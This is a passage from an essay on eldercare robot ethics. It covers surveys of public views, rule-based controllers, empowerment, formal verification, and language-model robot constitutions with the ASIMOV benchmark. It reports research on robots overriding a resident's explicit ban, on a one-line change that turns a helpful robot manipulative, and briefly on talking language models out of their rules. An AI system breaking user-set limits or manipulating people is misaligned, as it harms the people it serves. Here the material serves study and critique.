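The respondents also ranked the actions in each column by how much they violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. Vanderelst and Willems measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. With this many respondents, *W* nearly equals the average correlation between two people's rankings. So people ranked the autonomy actions fairly similarly but often disagreed about which breach of privacy was worse.

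In about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75% of respondents agreed on whether the robot may take the action. They allowed more when the condition was worse. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that respondents would permit about 45% of the privacy actions for mild vision impairment and 67% for acute schizophrenia. For the autonomy actions, the figures are 32% and 43%.

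From these answers, Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules:

1. Always repeat the request to take the medicine.
2. Never restrain the patient.
3. Always take some action if the patient would develop acute schizophrenia.
4. If the condition is severe, record the decision and tell the doctor, a trusted person, or both.
5. Never restrict the patient's autonomy over a less severe condition.

The answers support the rule against restraint much better than the rule to repeat the request. If nearly everyone thinks that restraining Annie is impermissible, a ban matches their view. But someone who thinks the robot *may* ask her again hasn't said that it *must*, since people permit many things they wouldn't require. The rule about telling her doctor has the same problem, which is more serious there because the robot would be relying on strangers' permission to pass on Annie's decision.

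The scenario also leaves out whether Annie has capacity and what she agreed to when the robot arrived. Vanderelst and Willems accept that respondents may have disagreed because they filled in such details differently, and they expect more agreement about a real robot in a specific setting.

The survey falls short as a fair procedure. A vote is legitimate partly because the voters have to live with the result, and half of these respondents would not turn 82 for at least 48 years. Their answers could still alert a developer, early and cheaply, to an action that most people would find outrageous.

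### A robot for a Swiss nursing home

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, consulted 23 people whom a robot in a Swiss nursing home would affect: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The robot would find residents, remind them about therapy and accompany them to the therapy room.

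Zhong and Schmiedel asked interview participants to choose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks and explain why. They also held two focus groups, and the residents' group watched a real robot demonstrate some of the interactions. They identified 22 values in all, including eight that weren't on their original list, such as individuality and collaboration. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety.

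Autonomy came further down, but this doesn't mean that participants cared less about it. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that it arose mainly when a resident refused therapy, while safety mattered throughout the journey. On refusal, every group thought that the resident should have the final say. They differed more on other points:

| Question | Residents | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| What should the robot do if a resident refuses therapy? | Accept the decision | Try to motivate the resident, then accept the decision |
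| May a resident walk back alone? | They wanted to choose | Caregivers feared that some residents couldn't judge the danger |
| What may it know about a resident's life? | They seemed willing to share hobbies and past jobs | All three relatives opposed giving it family information |
| May it pass on what it learns? | One resident stressed that conversations must stay confidential | Caregivers wanted to hear about residents' physical and psychological condition |
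| What does respect involve? | Recognising their rights and decisions | Two relatives wanted the robot to show some authority, politely |

Giving everyone an equal vote would be a poor way to decide whether a resident may walk back alone. The resident has the most at stake, but the 13 caregivers and therapists could outvote the five residents. Residents may also find it hard to speak freely. A member of the care staff accompanied the three residents in their focus group, which could have reassured them or discouraged complaints.

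Zhong and Schmiedel propose a response to these disputes that doesn't depend on which view is most common. The robot would discuss the walk back with the resident, accept a decision to go alone, and then notify staff, who can intervene if necessary. This could work well for someone who gets lost. But if staff then stop a competent resident in the corridor, she gains very little freedom from the robot accepting her decision. The proposal also needs a rule about when staff may intervene, which can't be derived from the interviews alone.

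A vote is better suited to questions about sharing the robot. One resident thought it fair for the robot to help other people during a therapy session instead of waiting outside. No resident can settle that alone, so the home could reasonably let the residents decide together. Zhong and Schmiedel caution that they studied a single home and that people elsewhere may have different priorities.

### Preferences shaped by low expectations

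One of the Swiss residents wanted to go back alone so as not to "burden" the robot too much. A robot doesn't get tired, so the resident may have learned this habit from depending on busy staff. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when somebody wants less because she has come to expect less. A rule based on such preferences would give residents less help while seeming to have their support.

Participants in the ACCOMPANY groups generally favoured coaxing lonely people to stay in touch with others, and Draper and Sorell take this to mean that nobody should have to settle for loneliness. But one participant knew three people in their nineties, two outgoing and one who wouldn't go out, and all three had always been that way. It would be arrogant to treat every modest wish as a symptom of poor care. A carer could test the Swiss resident's preference by explaining that the robot is free for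 the next half hour. If the resident still prefers to walk alone, the carer should accept that the preference is genuine.

### Testing principles against judgements

Another way to use people's views is to treat them as evidence about a principle. The philosopher John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a version that starts from the public's judgements about particular cases. The people running the process then apply several moral theories to those cases. Where a theory and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other until the two agree. Rawls wanted the people making the judgements to know the relevant facts, reason logically and imagine the position of everyone affected.

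Suppose designers start with the principle that a robot never reports on a competent person against his wishes. The focus groups' judgement about Louis conflicts with this principle, but the designers find a reason for the judgement: a refusal he gave hours earlier may no longer show what he wants. They should therefore revise the principle. The preference for saving people of high status has no such reason behind it, and most people would probably drop it if they imagined being the retired cleaner. The designers should reject this preference and keep the principle that residents count equally.

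Collective reflective equilibrium is a better basis for a rule that applies to everyone than consent, personal knowledge or a vote, because it takes people's views seriously without making them final. Designers can also give less weight to opinions about a robot nobody has tried, or to preferences that low expectations may have shaped. But the method gives designers a lot of discretion. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* concedes that it isn't exactly clear how to choose between revising a theory and revising a judgement, so designers could keep the judgements they like.

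Publishing each revision and the reason for it would at least let older people object. *Standards of practice in empirical bioethics research* similarly requires researchers to state explicitly how their questions address the moral issue they are studying. Reflection also can't replace missing evidence. If nobody has observed how people with advanced dementia react to a robot, healthy people won't find out by thinking carefully about it.

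### Fixed rules or personal settings

Before they had results, Vanderelst and Willems wrote on Robohub that if answers varied widely, each user might have to tune the robot substantially. People mostly agreed in only about half of the combinations, so there seems to be room for both fixed rules and user settings.

Who bears the consequences and whether the user can easily change her mind are better guides to which matters should have fixed rules than how far people agree. Nearly everyone might prefer the same speaking volume, but a woman who likes it louder should be able to turn it up. The number of reminders, the amount of conversation and the choice of whom to call after a fall mainly affect her, and she can change them later.

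The Polish students strongly favoured robots that adjust to individual users, with an average score of 4.4 out of 5. But offering settings doesn't guarantee that people get what they want. Suppose that 60 of 100 users want one reminder and 40 want two. A fixed rule of one reminder would be wrong for 40 people. Now suppose the robot starts with one reminder but lets users change the number. If 70 users with the same mix of preferences never change it, the default will still be wrong for 28 of them. Asking each person what they want when the robot arrives would help far more than adding a settings menu.

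Some matters shouldn't depend on a user's preference at all:

- No one should be able to set a robot to force medicine on people or lock them in, even if they choose this for themselves in advance. The robot couldn't tell whether someone who resisted had changed her mind. A person who fears wandering at night can choose an alarm that wakes a carer.
- A user can't give away other people's privacy or safety. A resident may talk to the robot about her son, but it shouldn't bring him up in the hallway or repeat what she said.
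- The robot must be honest with its user about what it records and what it can detect, or her choice of settings may rest on a mistake.
- She must be able to reverse her choices while she has capacity, including a choice to hand her daughter control.
- In a shared home, the robot should answer calls according to need, whatever most residents think of the person calling.

Switching off monitoring is a harder case. Draper and Sorell consider letting an older person pause it for short, clearly defined periods, for example during a private conversation. But a carer who mistreats her could pressure her into pausing it. Draper and Sorell cite a study in which 2.6% of people aged 66 and over in private households reported mistreatment by a relative, close friend or care worker in the past year. Banning pauses might protect some of them, but it would reduce privacy for everyone, including the 97.4%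 who reported no mistreatment.

Draper and Sorell leave the decision open, though they note that a person who can pause the robot may be no worse off than she was without a robot. That favours allowing pauses, with a fixed maximum length so that fall detection comes back on. The robot could also ask her later, when she is alone, whether she had wanted the pause and whether she would like to call anyone.

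If a user can no longer choose for herself, someone else has to choose the robot's settings, guided by what she used to want and how she reacts now. Her daughter might turn off the robot's night-time voice because it frightens her mother. But the daughter shouldn't turn off the night alarm so that she herself can sleep, unless someone else has agreed to answer it.

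## Building explicit rules into a robot

If an older woman asks for an alarm that wakes a carer when she wanders at night, the robot has to notice that she is up, tell wandering from a trip to the bathroom, and sound the alarm even if it is charging. Enforcing almost any rule takes the same four steps:

1. Sense the facts that the rule depends on.
2. Predict what each available action would lead to.
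3. Apply the rule to those predictions.
4. Override whatever other goals the robot has at the time.

### Four places where a rule can fail

The rule "Do not let her come to harm" can fail at any of these steps, even if everyone agrees it is a good rule.

A robot may fail to recognize danger. *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) describes a robot that watches a patient at night from across the room, because the patient doesn't want it to film up close. The robot detects an unusual movement but can't tell with any confidence from that distance whether it is an emergency. It could find out by moving closer, but the patient has refused to allow that.

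Predicting what will happen is even harder. Suppose an 82-year-old woman crosses her kitchen in socks. The robot has to predict whether she will slip and how she would react to a warning, because she might turn round to listen and lose her balance.

To apply Asimov's First Law, a programmer has to define "harm" in terms a computer can calculate. If the definition covers only falls, the robot will do nothing when an older person scalds her hand. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that people still argue in court about what counts as harm.

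Finally, the robot may predict a fall correctly but fail to act because it is stuck on its charger or because a safety system stops its motors whenever a person comes close.

These errors add up. If the robot gets each of the four steps right in 95% of dangerous situations, and the errors are independent, it will protect her in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of them.

Researchers have tried at least four ways of building explicit rules into robots. In most of their experiments, a person, a simulation or laboratory equipment supplied the facts the robot needed. The experiments therefore tested how well robots predict outcomes and apply rules more than how well they sense what is happening in a home.

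### The Andersons' medication reminder

Susan Anderson, who objected that the Three Laws permit people to mistreat robots, worked on an alternative with her husband Michael, a computer scientist. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they describe a program that decides how often to remind a patient about medicine and when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. It balances three duties: making sure the patient benefits from the medicine, preventing harm from missed doses, and respecting the patient's autonomy. None of the duties has strict priority, since another duty can outweigh it if enough is at stake.

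The Andersons used a learning algorithm to derive the rule for balancing the duties. They gave it cases in which ethicists agreed on the right decision, along with scores for how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and it searched for a principle that fit those decisions. Suppose one patient refuses an antibiotic and risks a dangerous infection, while another refuses a vitamin pill that would do him a little good. If the ethicists would press the first patient but not the second, the algorithm has to find a condition that is true in only one of the cases, such as a risk of harm. Each further case rules out some of the remaining candidate principles.

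The algorithm produced the principle that a robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. A small loss of benefit, unlike a failure to prevent harm, therefore doesn't justify pestering the patient. All the learning took place while the Andersons were designing the software, so the robot doesn't revise the principle during use.

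For each medicine, the overseer enters five things: when it is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good it could do, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot uses these to calculate how the duties change over time.

The tablet case, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Suppose that harm and lost benefit are each scored from 0 to 2 and rise steadily after a dose is due at 8 a.m. The robot waits until the harm reaches 0.5 or the lost benefit reaches 1 before reminding the 82-year-old again. It notifies her doctor only when the harm reaches 1 or the lost benefit reaches 2.

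| Medicine | Most harm | Most benefit | Reminds her again | Notifies the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual tablet | 1, after 24 hours | 2, lost after 12 hours | 2 p.m. | 8 p.m. |
| A drug that is dangerous to miss | 2, after 4 hours | 2, lost after 12 hours | 9 a.m. | 10 a.m. |
| A painkiller | 0 | 1, lost after 4 hours | Noon | Never |

For her usual tablet, the lost benefit after *t* hours is 2*t*/12, which reaches 1 after six hours and 2 after twelve. AZoRobotics, a trade news site, also gives a painkiller as an example of a medicine that the Andersons' robot would not insist on.

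The times depend heavily on what the doctor enters. If the doctor thinks the benefit of her usual tablet is lost after six hours instead of twelve, the robot will contact the surgery at 2 p.m. instead of 8 p.m.

The thresholds in this example are more lenient than the Andersons' principle, which doesn't exempt small harms. The principle also doesn't exempt harms that a patient has knowingly accepted, although the program assumes that the patient is a competent adult. If the 82-year-old has decided to stop taking her tablets, the robot will still remind her at two and notify her doctor at eight. It calculates how much is at stake in her refusal but doesn't check whether she has thought about it. If the robot asked her whether she forgot the tablet or chose to skip it, the principle could then treat the two cases differently.

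The Andersons think that machines shouldn't make decisions by themselves when ethicists disagree. The restriction is sensible, but it may rule out much care work. Older people and professional carers in the ACCOMPANY groups often disagreed about what to do when somebody refuses help, and ethicists might too.

The Andersons put their principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient and email the overseer. They also describe an imagined day in the life of EthEl, a more capable robot that makes rounds in an assisted-living facility. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later applied the approach to both a simulated and a real robot. These demonstrations show that the program runs on a physical machine, but finding out whether patients miss fewer doses or feel pestered would require a trial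 with them.

### A layer that simulates each action

A robot can also quickly simulate each possible action before acting. The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues tried this with small, simple robots called e-pucks. One e-puck stood in for a person and headed towards a hole. Another could move into its path so that the first would turn aside to avoid a collision.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains how the rescuer robot could compare outcomes. Each individual scores 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks whichever action is least bad for the person, so it may bump into them to keep them out of the hole.

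The rescuer robot diverted a single "person" from the hole every time. When two headed for it, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs, both in 9%, and neither in about 42%. The results varied with noise, which "person" moved first, and whether the robot had time to reach both, and no change to the rule would have given it more time.

Dieter Vanderelst, who also helped to run the survey about Annie, worked with Winfield on a separate "ethical layer" that sits on top of a robot's ordinary controls. For Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, the test was a simple game between two Nao robots about 60 centimetres tall. One was the assistant, and the other stood in for a human player. The floor had two buttons, one right and one wrong, and only the assistant knew which was which. About once a second, its ethical layer did the following:

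1. It listed five actions: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.
2. It worked out which button the player was heading for from the direction of movement.
3. It simulated where both robots would end up under each action, on the assumption that the player would go wherever the assistant pointed.
4. It scored each outcome.
5. It enforced the best action if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

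The score depends on *d*, the player's final distance from the wrong button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Suppose the buttons are one metre apart and the player is heading for the wrong one. If the assistant does nothing, the player ends up on the wrong button, which scores about 0.08. If it points to the right button, the player ends up there, which scores almost 1. The gap of 0.92 is well over 0.2, so the assistant points.

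In the experiments, the assistant waved its arms and pointed when the player set off for the wrong button, and left the player alone otherwise. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that chooses whose score counts:

- With the player's score, the robot helps.
- With its own score, it goes to the right button itself and ignores the player.
- With the player's score multiplied by −1, it points a player who was about to win to the wrong button.

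A robot that can predict how to help somebody can therefore use the same predictions to exploit or hurt them. The 82-year-old's supplier might never want to hurt her, but a robot with data on when she follows its suggestions could be very good at selling her things she doesn't need. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent this kind of misuse and that laws are needed.

In the experiments, real robots predicted outcomes, applied a rule and overrode their other behaviour as events unfolded. But much of the assistant's information came from outside. Vanderelst and Winfield told it which button was right, and four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on both robots' heads. The player was also programmed to go where the assistant pointed, so the prediction that it would do so was bound to come true, whereas a real woman of 82 might well ignore a small robot waving its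 arms at her. *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* (2019) describes an earlier test of the ethical layer, in which a second Nao again took the place of the human.

### Permission to break a rule

A different problem arises when the robot understands the situation reasonably well but its rules don't cover it. People sometimes break a rule to help someone, which researchers call pro-social rule bending. Ramanayake and Nallur's *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* presents a program that does the same.

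Their robot follows a resident who lives alone and records daily activities that might reveal cognitive problems. The resident tells it not to come into the bathroom, then stays in there longer than usual. The average stay is ten minutes, with a standard deviation of five. The robot can stay outside, go in or go to its charger. It decides as follows:

1. It lists the actions open to it.
2. It checks them against three rules, one of which says that it may not enter a room the resident has told it to keep out of until the resident lifts the ban.
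3. It scores each action for the resident's autonomy, the resident's wellbeing, and the robot's own availability, which depends on its battery.
4. It looks up the three most similar cases in a store of expert opinions.
5. It uses the scores, the opinions and a set of weights to decide whether it may break a rule.

Ramanayake and Nallur call the weights the robot's "character". They give wellbeing a weight of 9 and autonomy and availability 3 each, though whoever installs the robot could choose other values.

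They compared this rule-bending robot with one that always follows the three rules and one that only adds up the scores. All three stayed outside when the resident came out after ten minutes. When the resident never came out, the rule-following robot waited for ever. The robot that added up scores eventually went in, but the rule-bending robot went in 228 time steps earlier. At 30 seconds a step, that is nearly two hours, which could save someone's life.

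But when the resident was fine and just took 20 minutes, only the rule-bending robot went in. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that it violated the resident's autonomy for no gain. This could happen often, because the robot breaks the ban after about 15 minutes, one standard deviation above the average bathroom visit. If visit lengths roughly follow a bell curve, about 16% last longer than that, so the robot would walk in about once a day on someone who goes six times a day.

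The score for wellbeing also has an odd feature. When the robot can't see the resident, and isn't on its way to where it last saw them, the score is

*W* = 2 / (1 + e^(*k*(*T* − 30)/2)) − 1

where *T* is the number of steps since the robot lost sight of the resident. For a healthy resident, *k* is about 0.12 if there have been no emergencies in the past and 0.73 if there have been three. After 15 minutes, or 30 steps, both score 0. After 20 minutes, the resident with past emergencies scores −0.95 and the other −0.29, which makes sense. But after ten minutes, the scores are 0.95 and 0.29, as if three past emergencies made a person safer. The rule-bending robot still went in ten minutes earlier for a resident with that history, presumably because of the expert opinions.

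Ramanayake and Nallur say that they designed the formulas for the simulator and that a real robot would need more accurate ones. But because the formulas are explicit, other people can find such faults by reading them, before a robot intrudes on anyone.

The simulated robot couldn't knock, but a robot that could would avoid much of the dilemma. The 82-year-old could also add the exception to the rule herself: "Stay out of the bathroom unless I've been in there for 15 minutes and don't answer." A robot that followed this rule would respond to a collapse without breaking its promise.

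Nobody can foresee every exception to a rule, which is the argument for letting a robot bend its rules. But if the robot may break any rule whenever it scores doing so higher than following the rule, the woman can't rely on its promise to stay outside. It would be safer to let the robot break a rule only when her life may be in danger, and to have it tell her afterwards what it did and why.

All of this took place in a simulation, where the flat was a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The researchers chose the resident's path, wrote the formulas, and asked an experienced elder-care practitioner to validate the stored opinions.

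### Empowerment in place of laws

Salge and Polani would replace the list of rules with a quantity that a robot tries to keep high, called empowerment. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry to what it senses later. A person's empowerment is zero if she ends up in the same place whatever she does, and it rises with the number of different results she can reliably bring about. They proposed this partly because robots in 2017 couldn't interpret an instruction like "do no harm", though language models have since made this less difficult.

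The formula is

*E*(*r*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S* | *r*)

In this formula, *r* is the present state of the world, *A* is the agent's next few actions and *S* is what the agent senses after the last of them. *I* is the mutual information between *A* and *S*, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about what the agent will sense. The formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, written *p*(*a*), because it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what the agent actually does. With base-2 logarithms, which *Empowerment* (2013) uses by convention, the answer is in bits, and one bit is enough to choose reliably between two outcomes.

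If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives the proof. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the result, so the agent conveys the most information by picking one sequence of actions for each reachable state and making these sequences equally likely.

Suppose the 82-year-old is standing just inside her front door, and the floor and the ground outside are divided into squares. She has two moves, and in each she can go one square forward, back, left or right, or stay where she is. If she walks into a wall, she stays in the same square, which *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes as the usual convention.

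| Situation | Squares she could end up on | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open | 13 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| The door is open, but the robot is next to her, against the wall | 11 | log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits |
| The door is locked | 9 | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits |
| She has fallen and can't move | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

A robot that tried to keep an older woman's empowerment high would leave the door unlocked, stay out of her way and try to prevent falls. This is attractive because empowerment drops both when her liberty is restricted and when she falls, so the robot can compare the two harms, which it couldn't do under the First Law.

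Empowerment can also account for risk. When an action could have several results, the robot uses the average empowerment across them. If she has a chance *p* of falling at once when the door is open, her average empowerment is (1 − *p*) × 3.70. This is higher than the 3.17 she has with the door locked as long as *p* is below about 14%. Above that, the robot would lock the door.

But the 14% depends on how many squares there are outside. Empowerment measures how many options she has, regardless of which ones she cares about, so the figure would be the same whether she was going to her sister's funeral or fetching the milk. It would also be the same whether a fall kept her down for a minute or permanently, as long as it immobilised her for both moves.

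### Three kinds of empowerment

Salge and Polani match three versions of empowerment to Asimov's laws. The robot would choose its actions to raise all three.

| What the robot tries to raise | Closest law |
|---|---|
| The influence of the person's actions on what she senses | First |
| The influence of the person's actions on what the robot senses | Second |
| The influence of the robot's actions on what it senses | Third |

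The simulations of the person's own empowerment are the most encouraging. In one, a laser blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The best place for the robot is in the beam, where it blocks the laser so that she can pass. It has a reason to go there only when she is close enough to cross, so it wouldn't stay in the beam when nobody was near.

The version that corresponds to obedience is weaker. A robot scores well if it responds consistently to a person's actions, whatever the response is. A robot that always turned left when the 82-year-old said "stop" could score as well as one that stopped. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn how the robot responds to each of their actions and so build up a set of gestures. This would be hard for someone whose memory is failing, and she would already know what "stop" means.

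The version of empowerment that corresponds to self-protection can make a robot avoid people. An unpredictable person makes the results of the robot's actions less certain, which lowers its empowerment. In a computer game, a companion character stayed out of the player's line of fire because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. The researchers had to make it assume that the player wouldn't kill it. People with dementia can be hard to predict, so a robot that gave its own empowerment too much weight might avoid the people who most need its help.

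Salge and Polani also reject a strict ranking of the three kinds of empowerment, because the person's own empowerment would then settle almost every case. They consider a weighted sum of the three, but someone would have to choose the weights. They suggest that the person's own empowerment might be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead, because she would have fewer options later if the robot broke or stopped responding to her.

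It is hard to choose how far ahead the robot should look. Exercises that tire the 82-year-old now may keep her on her feet next year, but a robot that looks only a few seconds ahead would count only the strength they use up. Looking further ahead quickly requires much more computation because, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes, the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five choices per move, ten moves give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences. Researchers have found faster approximations, and Salge and Polani expect better ones.

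The robot also needs a model of what the person can do and sense. If a programmer models only the person's position, the robot protects only her mobility. Her calculated empowerment would stay the same if she were lonely or in pain, as long as she could still walk.

Salge and Polani describe only one physical robot. In a 2013 experiment, it followed a person while trying to preserve its own empowerment. It kept away from walls and avoided a narrow passage where it would have had less room to move. The engineers had programmed it directly to follow the person, and its model did not include how the person would behave. The experiment therefore tested how the robot protected itself. The evidence that empowerment can make a robot protect someone else comes from simulations.

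Salge and Polani's formula fixes a sequence of actions in advance, so it can't represent a woman who stumbles and grabs the robot's arm, which they saw as a limitation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures a person's empowerment given how the robot behaves, and lets each of the person's actions depend on everything that has happened so far. This fits life with a robot much better, though it still starts from a model of the robot and the home.

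### What formal verification can prove

Engineers can test a robot many times and still miss a situation in which it breaks its rule. Formal verification instead uses logic to prove that a program has a given property. In model checking, a common form of formal verification, a computer examines every possible run of the program.

Dennis and colleagues applied this to a robot like Winfield's rescuer. They rewrote its decision-making as a new program and placed the robot in a simulated 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. Two simulated people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

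They proved that the robot always reached its own destination. They couldn't prove that the people never fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. But they did prove that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that they have fallen in.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, the nearest point to its destination that it could safely reach. From there, the hole blocked its way to one of the two people, who fell in with a probability of about 72%, while the other never fell in. The robot still never broke the rule, because the rule applied only when it had a safe path.

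Dennis and colleagues also tested the decision-making program separately from any particular world. They gave it four possible actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the person has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. The model checker covered them all and proved that the program never chooses an action it predicts will put the person in the hole unless it predicts that every other action will too.

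The proof covers only what the program does with its predictions, which can be wrong. Dennis and colleagues say that the system can only be as good as its simulator. They add that the simulator looks just one action ahead, so the robot could choose a harmless action that leaves it with only bad options afterwards.

People also have to supply the priorities that the proof checks. In this program, an outcome is equally bad whatever the circumstances, and Dennis and colleagues think this is too simple for a home, where a robot has to balance privacy against reporting. A proof could show that the 82-year-old's robot always reports a fall to her daughter, but not that her daughter is the right person to tell.

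Verification is still worth doing because it could catch the one-line change that made Vanderelst and Winfield's robot aggressive, if somebody checked the program actually running on the robot. But if the 82-year-old collapses in a dim hallway and the robot misidentifies her as a coat, a verified program will leave her there even though it follows its rule correctly.

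## Written rules in robots run by language models

A doctor had to enter the harm of missing a tablet as a number before the Andersons' robot could decide when to mention it, but Asimov's laws contain no numbers. When somebody asked roboticists in 2009 about building the laws into real machines, they replied that the laws were in English and asked, "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, quote this reply and think that engineers can now give the rules, in English, to a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions. Researchers call such a list of rules a robot constitution.

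### How a model applies a written rule

A robot needs a model that can also interpret pictures, known as a vision-language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes one that takes in text, images, video and audio. The model produces only text, but it can call other programs, possibly including those that move a robot's arms.

Sermanet and colleagues check an instruction against a constitution as follows:

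1. They put the text of the constitution at the start of the model's input.
2. They add a picture of the scene, a description of the situation, and the instruction.
3. They ask whether the instruction violates the constitution.
4. The model answers yes or no, gives a reason, cites a rule and suggests a safer instruction.

In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model answered that this would break a rule about hazards and suggested turning off the stove first. Sermanet and colleagues would like a separate, protected model to make these checks and block bad instructions before they reach the robot's motors, but they haven't built one.

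Vague words work much better in a constitution than in code. Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robot broke the ban on entering the bathroom after about 15 minutes because of the numbers in its formulas. If a language model ran the robot, the 82-year-old could write, "Stay out of the bathroom unless I seem to need help." The model might take a shout or the sound of breaking glass as a sign that she needs help, even though no programmer had listed either.

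A robot run by a language model will probably follow a written rule, but it might not. Engineers can sometimes prove what a coded rule will do, whereas a language model may interpret the same rule differently when the scene or the wording changes. In live tests by Sermanet and colleagues, a model allowed someone to cut a banana on one occasion and on another generated the objection that the banana was fragile. People can also get language models to break their rules through conversation.

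### How researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. Sermanet and colleagues built theirs, called ASIMOV, from three kinds of material:

- They took pictures of ordinary homes and offices and had a model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change, and the model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene.
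- They turned reports from about 100 American emergency departments into questions. One describes a 68-year-old woman who fetches a chair to reach the top shelf of her closet, and asks whether standing on its very edge is undesirable.
- They generated dilemmas, some of them from science fiction.

People labelled 1,140 of the answers in the test sets. A model's score is the percentage of cases in which it agrees with the human labels.

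The same process produced constitutions, or lists of rules. For each dangerous scene, the model also wrote rules to prevent the danger, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Software then merged thousands of rules into one list by adding them one at a time and leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with rules already there.

The model then amended the rules by inventing a case that would break a rule, rewriting the rule to deal with it, and repeating this several times. For example, the First Law, taken literally, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The model amended the law to require the robot to minimise harm instead.

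### How the Three Laws scored

Sermanet and colleagues tested each constitution in two conditions. In the normal condition, the model answered the questions. In the other, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. This second condition shows how much the written rules contribute when the model's own judgement is no help. The table gives some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

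| Rules given to the model | Normal score | Score with values reversed | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 0 |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 370 |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 1,101 |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 12,545 |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 297,982 |

In the normal condition, the Three Laws raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points over having no rules, and the longest list raised it by about four. Most of the score evidently came from the model itself. The comparison also slightly favors the rules, as Sermanet and colleagues point out, because they asked the model without rules whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it violates a constitution.

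Longer lists of rules helped much more when the model's values were reversed. A rule like "Do not leave the fenced area" leaves little room for bad judgement, but the First Law requires the model to judge what counts as "harm".

Amending one list of 32 rules raised its average score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but every amended version of the Three Laws in the results did worse than the original. Perhaps the amendments gave the model more vague language to interpret.

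The effect of the Three Laws also depended on the model. On the injury questions alone, they lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. The injury test had only 163 human labels, so each change amounts to about two to four answers. With a generated list of six rules, both models scored higher, at 94.7% and 93.2%.

The longest list would be hard to use in a home. At six characters a word, it runs to about 50,000 words, the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues argue that people should review and edit a constitution before a robot uses it, but few older people would read one this long.

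A robot with a high score also might not respect its user's choices. To write the injury questions, the model paired each situation with actions that would make an injury more or less likely, and treated the safer actions as desirable. The people who then labelled some of the answers weren't the ones taking the risk. A robot that scored well could still object to the 82-year-old's steep walk, because staying at home would prevent a fall on the hill.

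### Rules from science fiction

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, applied a similar method to 824 works, mostly science fiction with some scientific books. They had a language model recall moments when a robot or computer made an important decision, then write alternative decisions, both good and bad. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, and more than 13,000 rules. In assembling one list of 128 rules, the software rejected 1,446 for overlapping with others and 579 for ethical problems.

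People labelled a test set of 264 answers to 51 questions. They approved of 21.2% of the choices made by the machines in the original stories. A model's judgments matched people's on 79.4% of the answers without a constitution and 95.8% with a generated one. With the model's values reversed, the figures were 23.3% without a constitution and 92.3% with one.

These scores are high partly because the test kept only answers that people agreed on. Nearly everyone thinks the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* should let the astronaut back into the ship. But the older people and carers who discussed Louis's falls disagreed about how much say he should have, and a test that leaves out disputed answers can't show how a robot would handle such a case.

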